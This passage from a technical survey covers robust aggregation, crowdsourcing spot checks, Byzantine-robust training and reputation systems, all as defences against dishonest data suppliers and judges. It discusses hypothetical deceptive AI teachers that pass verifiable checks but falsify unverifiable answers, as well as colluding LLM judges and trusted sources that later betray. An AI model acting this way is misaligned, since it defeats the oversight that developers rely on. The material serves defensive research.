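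A workload that does not grow can still be large. With α = 20 per cent, q = 20 per cent, γ = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the manager scores about 2,800 items, which is realistic, but each rater scores over six million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' figure is probably far from the best possible, and the formula they tentatively hope for would reduce it to about 800. The manager's figure is already close to the minimum.

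The manager cannot avoid rating some items by hand when the reliable raters are a minority. The adversary could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, so that its raters agree with each other just as closely about a different set of "best" items. Only the manager's own ratings distinguish the two groups. Because the manager rates after everyone else, the dishonest raters cannot adapt to those ratings.

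### When each rater answers only a few questions

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the honest minority can be if each rater gives only r yes-or-no answers. If honest raters err independently with probability p, a developer with enough raters and a fixed number of verified items can recover almost all the true answers when

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

When each rater gives ten answers and honest raters make no errors, more than one rater in 1,024 has to be honest. The threshold rises to about one in 357 if honest raters are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

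Suppose each rater answers two yes-or-no questions, so there are four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the raters are honest and never wrong, the true pair appears more than a quarter of the time, whatever the others do. At least one other pair must then appear less than a quarter of the time, so the developer can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of questions leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers. For example, if the only two left are "yes to everything" and "no to everything", checking one answer by hand would decide between them. If a quarter or fewer of the raters are honest, the adversary can make all four pairs equally common, and the data then contain no information about the true answers.

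The method needs enough raters to cover every possible set of r questions, which takes more than n^r raters for n questions. With 1,000 questions, that is more than a million raters if each answers two questions, and more than 10^30 if each answers ten. The fast version of the algorithm also needs a number of verified answers that grows as 4^r, which at r = 10 is about a million times some constant. A slower version would need only a few hundred for 90 per cent accuracy, if the constants are small. The one-in-1,024 figure is therefore an information-theoretic result, not a practical target.

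### Using checks to remove raters

In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) use verified labels to shrink the dishonest majority. The developer puts each question to many raters and accepts their answer if they agree strongly enough. Otherwise, the developer pays for a verified answer and drops every rater who got that question wrong.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters are honest and never wrong. If more than 80 raters give the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is right. If the 80 dishonest raters all give the same false answer, only 80 agree, which triggers a check by hand that removes them all. If 30 of them answer correctly to blend in, the check removes the other 50, and the honest share of raters rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Dishonest raters therefore have to answer correctly to avoid being removed.

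If honest raters never make mistakes, this takes about 1/α verified labels, however many questions the student needs to learn from. Zeng and Shen also allow for honest mistakes, but only if the honest error rate is below α/16, because otherwise the checks might remove honest raters too quickly. When α is 20 per cent, that limit is 1.25 per cent, and few people who label difficult data are that accurate.

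Checking every rater individually takes more work. An account with 5 per cent wrong answers has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 59 random spot checks, so a developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of catching each such account needs 59 checks per account, or 590,000 checks for 10,000 accounts. Steinhardt and colleagues keep the number of checks from growing with the number of raters by grouping raters who agree with each other, so the manager only has to judge the groups.

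Spot checks can also deter careless work, if pay depends on them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares paying raters a fixed reward for unchecked items with paying them by peer prediction, which bases the reward on other raters' answers. Adding peer prediction made things worse. Neither scheme would deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the pay.

### Do honest sources resemble each other?

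Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, show how much depends on this in a simpler task, learning how often each of several possible values occurs. Suppose that each source supplies n examples, that an adversarial fraction ε of sources is corrupt, and that honest sources may differ from the target distribution by up to η. The error floor is then

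η + ε/√(2n)

where both η and the error are the sum of the differences over all the values. With 200 examples per source and 10 per cent of sources corrupt, the second term is 0.5 per cent, compared with a floor of 10 per cent for pooled data. But if honest sources can differ from the target by 5 per cent, the floor rises to 5.5 per cent, and extra data per source removes almost none of it. An adversary can hide anywhere within the range of honest variation. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends this approach to yes-or-no classification.

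Jain and Orlitsky's efficient algorithm removes batches that deviate too far from the median, much as the variance-based filter removes points. In simulations under the shared-distribution assumption, it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the corrupt batches, even when 49 per cent of batches were corrupt.

Developers can enforce the assumption for raters by assigning questions at random, but they cannot enforce it for websites or data suppliers that specialise. A source of legal documents will differ from nine sources of computer code even if it is honest. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result about honest sources that agree on the right answers but cover different questions. A developer can learn a good rule for each of these sources separately, but cannot robustly learn one rule for all of them.

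Honest people may also disagree when labels express preferences. Meister and Valiant suggest using their method to extract the preferences of one group, such as full-time students, from a large survey that didn't record who was a student. Verified answers from a few students are enough to find the rest. These methods therefore treat raters as "honest" if they agree with the person doing the checking. If a developer verifies a few judgments about which chatbot reply is better, the method could discard sincere raters with different tastes along with the saboteurs.

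### Extra accounts and predictable checks

A guarantee based on the number of corrupt sources fails if one person can pose as many sources. In the example with ten sources, the one corrupt source needs only nine more accounts to control ten out of 19, which is more than half. Methods that return a list are less affected. If the adversary went from ten accounts to 91 against the same nine honest ones, the list would grow from about two entries to about 11, and choosing from it would take only a few more checks. But in the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, the raters' workload grows with 1/α³, where α is the honest fraction of accounts, so it would be nearly 150 times as large.

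When the sources are people, identity checks help to the extent that they work. Behavioural tests may not work, since Westwood (2025) reports in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that an AI respondent passed 99.8 per cent of the quality checks meant to detect such respondents. When the sources are AI teachers, the developer controls the number of accounts, but ten copies of one model are still one source. Models that share training data may not be fully separate sources either.

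All the calculations about checks assume that suppliers cannot tell which items the developer will verify. If they can, they can pass the check by answering only those items correctly. Labelling platforms often reuse a small set of questions with known answers, and Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can learn to recognise such a set. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) gives the same warning about people with many accounts.

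As with calibration data, the remedy is to choose the items at random after everyone has submitted their work, which is how Steinhardt and colleagues collect the manager's ratings. The drawback is that someone has to check fresh items each time instead of reusing old answers. Zeng and Shen's method is more vulnerable because it checks raters during the work and continues to rely on those who pass. Their analysis assumes each rater's behaviour is fixed, so it doesn't cover a rater who starts lying after the last check.

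### Can the checker recognise the truth?

These methods take the checker's judgment as the standard. Steinhardt and colleagues define an item's true quality as the rating the manager would give it on average, and Zeng and Shen assume an expert who is always right.

Random mistakes by the checker do limited damage. If the checker picks the wrong one of two answers 10 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many checks, as with random label flips. Zeng and Shen's method would need changes to handle even these mistakes, because one wrong answer marked as verified makes it drop every honest rater who got that question right.

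Systematic mistakes are much worse. Suppose two groups of raters disagree about a set of hard questions, and the checker finds the false answer more convincing 60 per cent of the time. After 500 checks, the results taken together will almost always favour the wrong group, so more checking makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which over 60 per cent of people said confidently that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). They use it to show that a majority can be wrong, but a checker chosen from the same population would probably have been wrong too.

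A careful checker might verify only the questions that people can judge reliably. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) does something similar for preference data, using highly certain comparisons as check questions. But the semi-verified model requires verified points from the same distribution as the honest data, and a sample of only easy questions doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose people can judge 700 of 1,000 questions, and two teachers answer all 700 correctly but disagree on the other 300. Both would pass every check. If either teacher is honest, a list of both sets of answers would contain the right set, but the developer could not tell which one it was.

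The developer also most needs a teacher for those 300 questions. The problem is less serious where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a formal proof, or where the answer can be checked later, as with a forecast. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) also relies on checking being easier than finding. It trains a small verifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to select reasoning for a larger training set. However, such a verifier is itself a learned trust filter, trained only on questions that people could mark, so a deceptive teacher could behave differently on the 300 disputed ones.

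## How many dishonest overseers can a panel or aggregation rule withstand?

When no trusted person can check an answer, a developer can combine scores from a panel of judges, but some of the judges may be dishonest. Engineers who train one model on many machines face a similar problem. Each machine computes an update (a gradient) from its own data, and a faulty or hostile machine can send anything. Engineers call such a machine Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the study of rules that combine many reports into one result and keep it reasonable when some reports are arbitrary. The adversarial fraction in this work is the share of participants that are Byzantine.

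Three honest judges give a reply 7, 7 and 8 out of ten, and two colluders give it 10. The mean is 8.4, more than a point above the honest judges' mean of 7.3. The median is 8, up from 7 without the colluders but still within the range of honest scores. If the judge who gave 8 joins the colluders and gives 10, the median becomes 10, while the mean rises only to 8.8.

Once most evaluators are colluding, the median can be worse than the mean. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a simulation by the company DGrid AI, in which five automatic evaluators scored language models' outputs. Without attackers, the median tracked true quality better than the mean did, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.58, partly because one honest evaluator's scores were negatively correlated with true quality.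 But when 80 per cent of evaluators marked everything down, rewards fell by 57 per cent under the median and 52 per cent under the mean. Giving more weight to evaluators who agreed with the consensus did not help, because the attackers had helped to set it.

### Rules for combining reports

A judge may score several qualities at once, and a training update contains millions of numbers, so the aggregation rules have to combine lists of numbers. Let n be the number of participants and f the largest number of them that may be Byzantine.

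The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each number and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls on this point with the same strength however far away it is, so a minority cannot gain influence by sending extreme values. Krum adds up each report's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the report with the lowest total.

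| Rule | Byzantine participants allowed | Out of 5 | Out of 10 | Must the developer set f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Geometric median | Fewer than n/2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Krum | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Krum tolerates fewer dishonest judges than the other robust rules because colluders can send identical reports. With five judges, two of them dishonest (f = 2), Krum would compare each score with only its nearest neighbour. The two dishonest 10s would match each other as exactly as the two honest 7s, so Krum could select either score.

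The trimmed mean, which sports officials can use to guard against bribed judges, has some theoretical support. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) consider experts who give yes-or-no reports. Up to k of them are dishonest and may know the truth, see everyone else's reports and collude. Guo and Kong prove that dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest minimises worst-case regret when error is the absolute difference from the truth. Regret is the extra error compared with an ideal rule that sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. The proof requires that the honest experts are all equally accurate and that the dishonest share stays below a limit that depends on how informative the honest experts are. Within that limit, regret depends on the share of dishonest experts rather than their number, so 20 out of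 100 do as much harm as two out of ten. Guo and Kong also show that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage when reports aren't limited to yes or no.

### A test with corrupted judges

Developers who use a panel of language models as judges commonly average the scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replace the average with the geometric median in *ROPOLL*. They had 13 open-weight models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score replies from the benchmarks HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. They then formed panels of three and corrupted each judge's scores for each reply at random, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent.

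When a judge rates several qualities, the geometric median has an advantage over a separate median for each quality because it uses the combined distance across them. If the true scores for two qualities are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, a corrupted report of 0 and 5 contains scores that are each possible, but together they are about 3.5 units from the truth.

| What the corrupted scores became | Geometric median compared with the mean |
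|---|---|
| Values far outside the scale | Far better: an error of 9.2 against 4,951 in the most extreme case |
| A random mix of top and bottom marks | Better: for one panel, 1.18 against about 1.45 at 30 per cent corruption |
| All zeros | Within 0.3 of each other |
| The mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 of each other |
| The true scores plus random noise | Slightly worse |
| No corruption | Worse by up to 6.4 per cent, typically about 1 per cent |

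The most striking ratio in these results is the least useful, because it relies on an error of 9.2, which is too large for any score within HelpSteer 2's scale of 0 to 4 to produce. A developer could reject scores outside that scale. The result for random top and bottom marks is more informative. In that test, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total also beat a single judge with 675 billion, whose error under the same corruption was 1.55.

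A three-judge panel can tolerate one corrupted judge. At a corruption rate of 30 per cent, two or three of the judges are corrupted on about 22 per cent of replies, and at 50 per cent this happens on half of them. If two corrupted judges contradict each other, the honest judge still has some influence. If they submit the same false scores, the geometric median lands exactly on those scores, while the mean still gives the honest judge's scores a one-third weight. This may partly explain why the two rules were so close for zeros and mirror images, where corrupted judges agree. Acharya and colleagues also point out that, on a bounded scale, those errors can partly cancel in the mean. Each judge was corrupted independently, whereas colluders would choose the same replies to corrupt.

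Surprisingly, adding more noise in the random-noise experiment made all the rules more accurate. The noise replaced a judge's own scores with the true scores plus a random error, so the judges' ordinary mistakes must have done more damage than the noise. This is probably because, unlike the judges' mistakes, the random errors were independent.

Acharya and colleagues measured this dependence directly. They counted a judge as failing on a reply if its scores differed from the reference scores by more than a set threshold. On HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, the average correlation between two judges' failures was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the threshold. Three such judges count as about 1.5 independent ones under the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.18 effective votes. Under that formula, the effective number of judges can't exceed one divided by the correlation, so at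 a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, however many judges are added.

This undermines the theoretical guarantee. For correlated judges, the error bound holds with probability at least

1 − 1/(β²N)

where N is the effective number of judges and β is a safety margin. The margin has to be smaller than ½ − α, where α is the adversarial fraction of judges. So β² is always below a quarter, and the expression is negative unless N is more than four. With correlations around 0.5, N never gets past two, so no panel of such judges is large enough for the guarantee to mean anything. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that it is uninformative for their panels of three.

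### Errors that judges share

If five judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. Adding judges helps only in the first case, where a panel of 25 would be wrong about once in 2,700 questions.

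Colluders who always vote for the wrong answer change these figures as follows.

| Colluders among five judges | Wrong majority if honest errors are independent | Wrong majority if honest judges err together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The median of five judges nominally tolerates two colluders, but those two can still make the panel wrong on nearly half of all questions. They need only one of the three honest judges to err, which happens more often when the honest judges err on different questions than when they err on the same ones. Independent errors can therefore hurt a panel that is close to its limit. They protect a larger panel with few colluders, because a wrong majority there requires several honest judges to err at once, which is more likely when their errors are shared.

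Several recent measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using results for 349 models from one leaderboard and 71 from another. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of those. The two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so a developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may make the panel less independent.

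*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions. Wrong answers rarely form a majority when they scatter over several options, but here they were concentrated on one.

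Using judges from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models tested got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly, which a filter would treat as high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is. In one comparison, the models had only 12 missed questions in common, and the rate at which they chose the same wrong option was not significantly above chance.

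Shared training can thus have the same effect as collusion, even if no one intends it. Robust rules offer no protection, because they discount whichever report is furthest from the others, and when most judges share a mistake, that report comes from the judge who is right. Shared training can also reduce what an adversary has to control. If three of five judges learned from the same corrupted dataset, one dishonest supplier has produced three Byzantine judges. A deceptive teacher whose answers the panel evaluates may not need to corrupt any judge if it can predict which wrong answers they all accept.

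A developer with some verified answers can measure how often each pair of judges errs together and pick a panel whose members rarely do. This is better than counting the companies behind the judges, but it measures only honest errors, because judges that collude could behave independently on the verified questions.

### Small biases that add up

Training combines updates thousands of times, while a panel that scores one reply decides only once. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that an adversary can exploit this repetition. Each honest update is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of data. Colluders can add a bias smaller than this noise, always in the same direction, so that no single round looks suspicious. The bias accumulates over many rounds because the noise mostly cancels out and the bias does not.

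For example, suppose the honest updates from 25 machines vary with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction. Five of the machines collude and send updates that are 1 unit too high, well within the normal range. The median then shifts by about 0.3 in every round, more than the mean's 0.2, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it the colluders' values are. Random variation moves the median by a similar amount in one round. After 100 rounds, however, the bias has added up to about 32 units and the random variation to only about 3.

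Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every rule without memory has this weakness. If the result does not depend on who sent which update in earlier rounds, some error remains however long training continues. This error is at least proportional to δσ², where δ is the adversarial fraction of machines and σ² is the variance of an honest update. All the rules in the table above are without memory.

The proposed remedy is for each machine to send its momentum, a running average of its own recent updates. Averaging over about 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation of honest reports in the example from 1 to about 0.1. A colluder's constant bias of 1 does not shrink, so it is now ten standard deviations from the honest mean.

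One defence combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server compares each report with the previous round's result, pulls any report more than a distance τ away back to that distance, and then takes the average. This was tested in an image-recognition experiment with 25 machines, of which five were Byzantine in most attacks and 11 in one. Momentum generally helped every rule, and clipping with momentum did best in almost every case, coming close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

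The proof for centred clipping covers adversarial fractions of up to 10 per cent, and its constants are so large that the bound says little about the actual error. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, later proved that the rule's breakdown point is one half. They also showed how large its error can be long before that. If honest machines have different data and all the outliers pull in the same direction, the result can miss the honest average by

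√(δ/(1 − 2δ))

times the typical distance of an honest update from that average. This comes to 0.35 when a tenth of the machines are Byzantine and 0.71 when a quarter are. The error also compounds from round to round.

Momentum works only if the same participants are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could be Byzantine in each round, their lower limit on error would apply to every method, including those with memory. An adversary who can open new accounts comes close to this situation, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

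### When honest participants disagree

The limit of one half assumes that honest participants would send roughly the same thing. Like honest data suppliers that specialise, they often don't. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculate how much this lowers the breakdown point. They assume that the average squared distance between an honest update and the honest average is at most

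G² + B² × (length of the honest average)²

Here G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best possible model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. The breakdown point is then

1 / (2 + B²)

An example with ten participants shows why. Three want the model's replies to be much longer, three want them to stay as they are, and four barely care. The overseer knows that three of the ten are dishonest, but not which three. If the three who want no change are dishonest, the best model for the honest seven gives much longer replies. If the three who want longer replies are dishonest, the best model keeps replies as they are. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule can choose correctly in both, and three dishonest participants out of ten are enough to defeat any rule.

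In the first case, three of the honest updates have length g and the other four are close to zero. Their average has length 3g/7, and their variance is 4/3 of the square of the average's length, so B² is 4/3 and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly 30 per cent. For f dishonest participants out of n, the same calculation gives B² = (n − 2f)/f, so f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

Below the breakdown point there is still an error floor. If ε is the adversarial fraction of participants, the floor is proportional to

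G² × ε / (1 − (2 + B²)ε)

| B | Breakdown point | Floor at ε = 10%, as a multiple of G² | Floor at ε = 20%, as a multiple of G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.25 | No bound |

These multiples leave out a constant that depends on the learning problem. At 10 per cent, honest disagreement of this kind makes little difference unless B is large. At 20 per cent, it can triple the floor or remove the bound.

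Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest machines held images of only one digit, which is about as much disagreement as the task allows. The researchers added between one and nine Byzantine machines that sent reversed updates, and tried the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum. All four rules failed once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter, which here means four or more Byzantine machines, since three out of 13 is 23 per cent and four out of 14 is 29 per cent. They failed even though the server first averaged every update with its nearest neighbours to make the honest ones more alike.

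Averaging updates before applying a robust rule is the usual response to disagreement, as González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) explain in *ByzFL*, because robust rules otherwise discard honest but unusual participants as outliers. But averaging can also weaken the rule. Bucketing, one form of this averaging, puts the updates into random groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Wang and colleagues note that groups of two can lower the breakdown point from one half to one quarter. If three of ten updates are corrupted and fall into different pairs, three of the five pair averages are corrupted, and attackers can control the median of those averages. Without bucketing, the median would have tolerated four corrupted updates.

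Some robust rules go wrong even when everyone is honest. If honest values are +1 and −1 equally often, their mean is close to 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated a more realistic version with handwritten digits. Half the images showed one digit, about a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. Under rules based on the median or geometric median, accuracy stopped at 75 per cent because the model learned only the two most common digits, which together made up that share of the images. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

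### Sincere minorities and manipulators

Ignoring the rarer digits is plainly a mistake, since every image has a correct label. Preferences are harder to judge, because sincere people disagree about them. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) argues for training language models on preference data that stay with the hospitals, firms or communities that produced them. It compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may prefer the same replies, so their updates may be identical, and no existing rule can tell them apart. The same problem arises in the dispute about longer replies.

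Jiang and colleagues propose recruiting a small set of trusted participants and rejecting updates that are much larger than theirs or point in a very different direction. They also propose testing whether a participant's preferences are sensible on prompts where the safe answer is already known. They concede that both remedies make attacks harder but neither solves the underlying problem. An attacker could follow the trusted participants on everything except the one subject it cares about, and it could pass the test on known prompts just as a strategic supplier passes predictable spot checks. The first remedy would also exclude the sincere community unless the trusted participants included somebody from it or somebody who shares its views.

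The third remedy is to decide in advance how far honest preferences may differ from a shared starting point and to treat anyone further away as adversarial. This gives the developer a clear rule and makes a mathematical guarantee possible. But judging honesty by distance excludes a sincere community with very unusual preferences and admits a manipulator with moderate ones. Jiang and colleagues have not tested this remedy against attackers.

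Choosing the distance is partly a political decision. By Allouah and colleagues' formula, if admitting more varied communities raised B from 1 to 2, the share of dishonest participants that any rule could withstand would fall from a third to a sixth. A narrower range would allow a rule to withstand more dishonest participants, but it would count some sincere people as dishonest.

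## Can a supplier earn trust honestly and then abuse it?

The median and similar rules weight every participant equally, whatever its record. A developer who keeps records can instead give more weight to sources that have been right before, but a source can behave well just to gain that weight. A labelling firm might supply good labels for a year and then corrupt the few hundred it cares about. A deceptive teacher might answer correctly until it reaches a question whose answer it wants to falsify. In both cases the record is genuine up to that point, so examining it more closely does not help.

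Computer scientists have proved limits on how much harm such a supplier can do. Most of these limits apply to total harm over a long series of decisions, so a supplier that cares about only a few cases can do a lot of damage in those cases without exceeding the limits.

### Weighted majority voting

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyses one of the simplest ways to learn whom to trust. In a common version, N advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the developer chooses the answer with more total weight behind it. Once the correct answer is known, the developer halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

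Let m be the number of mistakes the best adviser makes and M the number the developer makes. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves that

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N)

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the developer makes a mistake, advisers with at least half of the weight were wrong, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most N(3/4)^M. But the best adviser alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, so

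(1/2)^m ≤ N (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms gives the bound, because 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

With 100 advisers, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the developer makes at most about 40, however many questions there are and whatever the other 99 advisers do. Another set of lecture notes, also called *Learning from Experts*, allows them to collude and to know everything in advance. One good adviser is enough here, whereas the median needs an honest majority. Fake accounts also do little damage, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of advisers. Adding a million advisers would raise it from 40 to 72.

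Choosing one adviser at random each time, with probability proportional to weight, improves the guarantee. In the same example, the expected number of mistakes is at most 23. If the developer also cuts weights by a tenth instead of a half, the expected number of mistakes can come close to the best adviser's over a long series. When the best adviser makes 1,000 mistakes, the bound is 1,100, compared with about 2,400 for the original method. No rule without randomness can guarantee fewer than twice the best adviser's mistakes. Suppose one adviser always answers yes, another always answers no, and the truth is always the opposite of what the rule chooses. The rule is wrong every time, but one adviser is right at least half the time.

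The guarantee requires the developer to learn the truth after every question. Developers who use a weak teacher because nobody can check its answers cannot do this. Checking a random sample afterwards is a partial substitute. If the developer checks a tenth of the questions and adjusts the weights only after those checks, the same argument limits the expected number of mistakes to 2.41(m + 10 log₂ N), or about 184 in the example.

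The other condition is that every mistake costs the same, and this is the one a patient adversary can exploit.

### One costly betrayal

Suppose one of the 100 advisers has never been wrong and each of the others has made 10 mistakes. The leader has a weight of 1, and the other 99 have a combined weight of 99/1,024, or about 0.097, so the leader can outvote all of them together. If it starts to lie while the others answer correctly, its weight halves with each lie and drops below their combined weight only after the fourth, when it reaches 1/16. By then the developer has accepted four false answers that the other 99 advisers rejected.

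Four mistakes are well within the guarantee. But if the adviser lies only on questions where a mistake causes 1,000 times the usual loss, those four cause as much loss as 4,000 ordinary mistakes. The guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, so if a single mistake can cause a loss of up to L, the bound on total loss is L times the bound on mistakes.

Harsher penalties help only a little, because the developer imposes them after the damage. Reducing an adviser's weight to zero at the first mistake would limit the leader to one false answer. However, Littlestone and Warmuth point out that this rule eventually leaves nobody to consult if every adviser is wrong at some time. They also propose a variant that never lets a weight fall below a minimum, so advisers with a poor early record can regain influence quickly if the former leader becomes permanently unreliable. The variant is designed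 for such lasting changes, but a single betrayal is over before the weights have adjusted.

A developer can prepare for a betrayal by capping each adviser's influence in advance. If no adviser may hold more than 10 per cent of the total weight, the most trusted adviser needs about four allies with equally good records to control half of it. The cap also means the developer makes less use of an adviser who really is much better than the rest.

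The developer can also require a stake, a deposit that the supplier loses if caught cheating, though this deters only suppliers who care about the money. If a supplier could gain $10,000 from a corrupted label and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit has to be at least $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

### Influence that grows with past usefulness

A fixed cap treats a newcomer and a source with years of good work alike. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a cap that rises with a rater's contribution. Their system predicts how much a particular person will like an item. Raters arrive one at a time, and each changes the prediction. When the person later rates the item, the system calculates how much each rater's change reduced or increased the error.

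Suppose error is the squared difference between the predicted rating and a person's actual rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rater moves a prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and the person rates the item 1. The error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the rater earns 0.21. If the person had rated the item 0, the error would have risen to 0.64, and the rater would have done 0.39 of harm. The system, called the influence limiter, scales down each rater's effect on the next item so that the most harm the rater could do never exceeds the good it has done so far plus a small starting allowance. To move a prediction the full distance from 0.5 to 0.8, a rater needs past successes worth about twice the 0.21 earned here.

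The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept. No identity can do more than c/n of net harm, so an attacker with n identities can do at most c. This limit holds no matter how many raters are honest.

A betrayal is still possible, because the limit applies to net harm. A rater that has removed 100 units of error can later add 100, but the system is then almost no worse off than if that rater had never taken part. A developer who measures harm by the actual damage could also require a supplier to have done 1,000 units of good before it may influence a case where a mistake would do 1,000 units of damage. That would block the betrayal in the earlier example, if the developer can tell beforehand in which cases a mistake would do that much damage.

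The limiter also makes it harder to build a record by copying, because a rater who repeats the current prediction doesn't change it and so earns nothing. Under weighted majority voting, by contrast, an account that repeats the best adviser's answers gains the same weight as that adviser.

The drawback of this protection is that honest raters also start with almost no influence, so the system discards much of their information. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). A rater with little influence can do only a little good, so its cap starts tiny and grows by multiplication. If each good rating doubled the cap, it would take 10 ratings to go from a thousandth to 1, and 20 to go from a millionth to 1.

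They also prove that, in the worst case, every system with this kind of robustness has to lose about that much, because a fake account can build a good record by luck. Among 1,000 accounts that guess at random on yes-or-no items, about one will get the first 10 right. A system that has to withstand 1,000 fake accounts therefore can't give a rater much influence just for getting 10 right. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, no record is long enough to earn trust, and the system would have to ignore everyone.

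The accounting covers only the immediate change to a prediction. A rater who misleads the system about later items isn't penalized for those errors, and Resnick and Sami regard this as a serious gap. The gap would be larger for training data, where a label's effect appears only after the student has trained on it together with many others.

### What each dishonest user costs

The influence limiter needs the same rater to advise the same person repeatedly. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers large communities where two users may never meet twice. In each round, an interaction is proposed between two users, chosen at random or by some outside process, and each can gain or lose up to L if it goes ahead.

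A central algorithm keeps a trust level for every pair of users, which is the probability that it lets them interact. All the trust levels start at 1. After each interaction, the algorithm makes small adjustments, trying to separate groups of users whose interactions go badly and to join those whose interactions go well. The guarantee compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have got by always dealing with each other and never with anyone else. For N users and T interactions, the shortfall is at most proportional to

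L × (N T²)^(1/3)

With k = T/N interactions per user, each dishonest user therefore causes the honest ones to lose at most about L × k^(2/3). Christiano also proves that no system can reduce this loss below about L × k^(1/2) in the worst case, because honest users need that many bad experiences to identify the dishonest ones. The table sets the constants to 1.

| Interactions per user | Most that each dishonest user costs | Least that any system can guarantee | Most it costs per interaction |
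|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22L | 10L | 0.22L |
| 1,000 | 100L | 32L | 0.10L |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000L | 1,000L | 0.01L |

The total damage keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of interactions. This result holds even when most users are dishonest. If a fifth of users are honest, each honest user's share of the damage is up to L × k^(2/3) × 5, however large the community is. The result also holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

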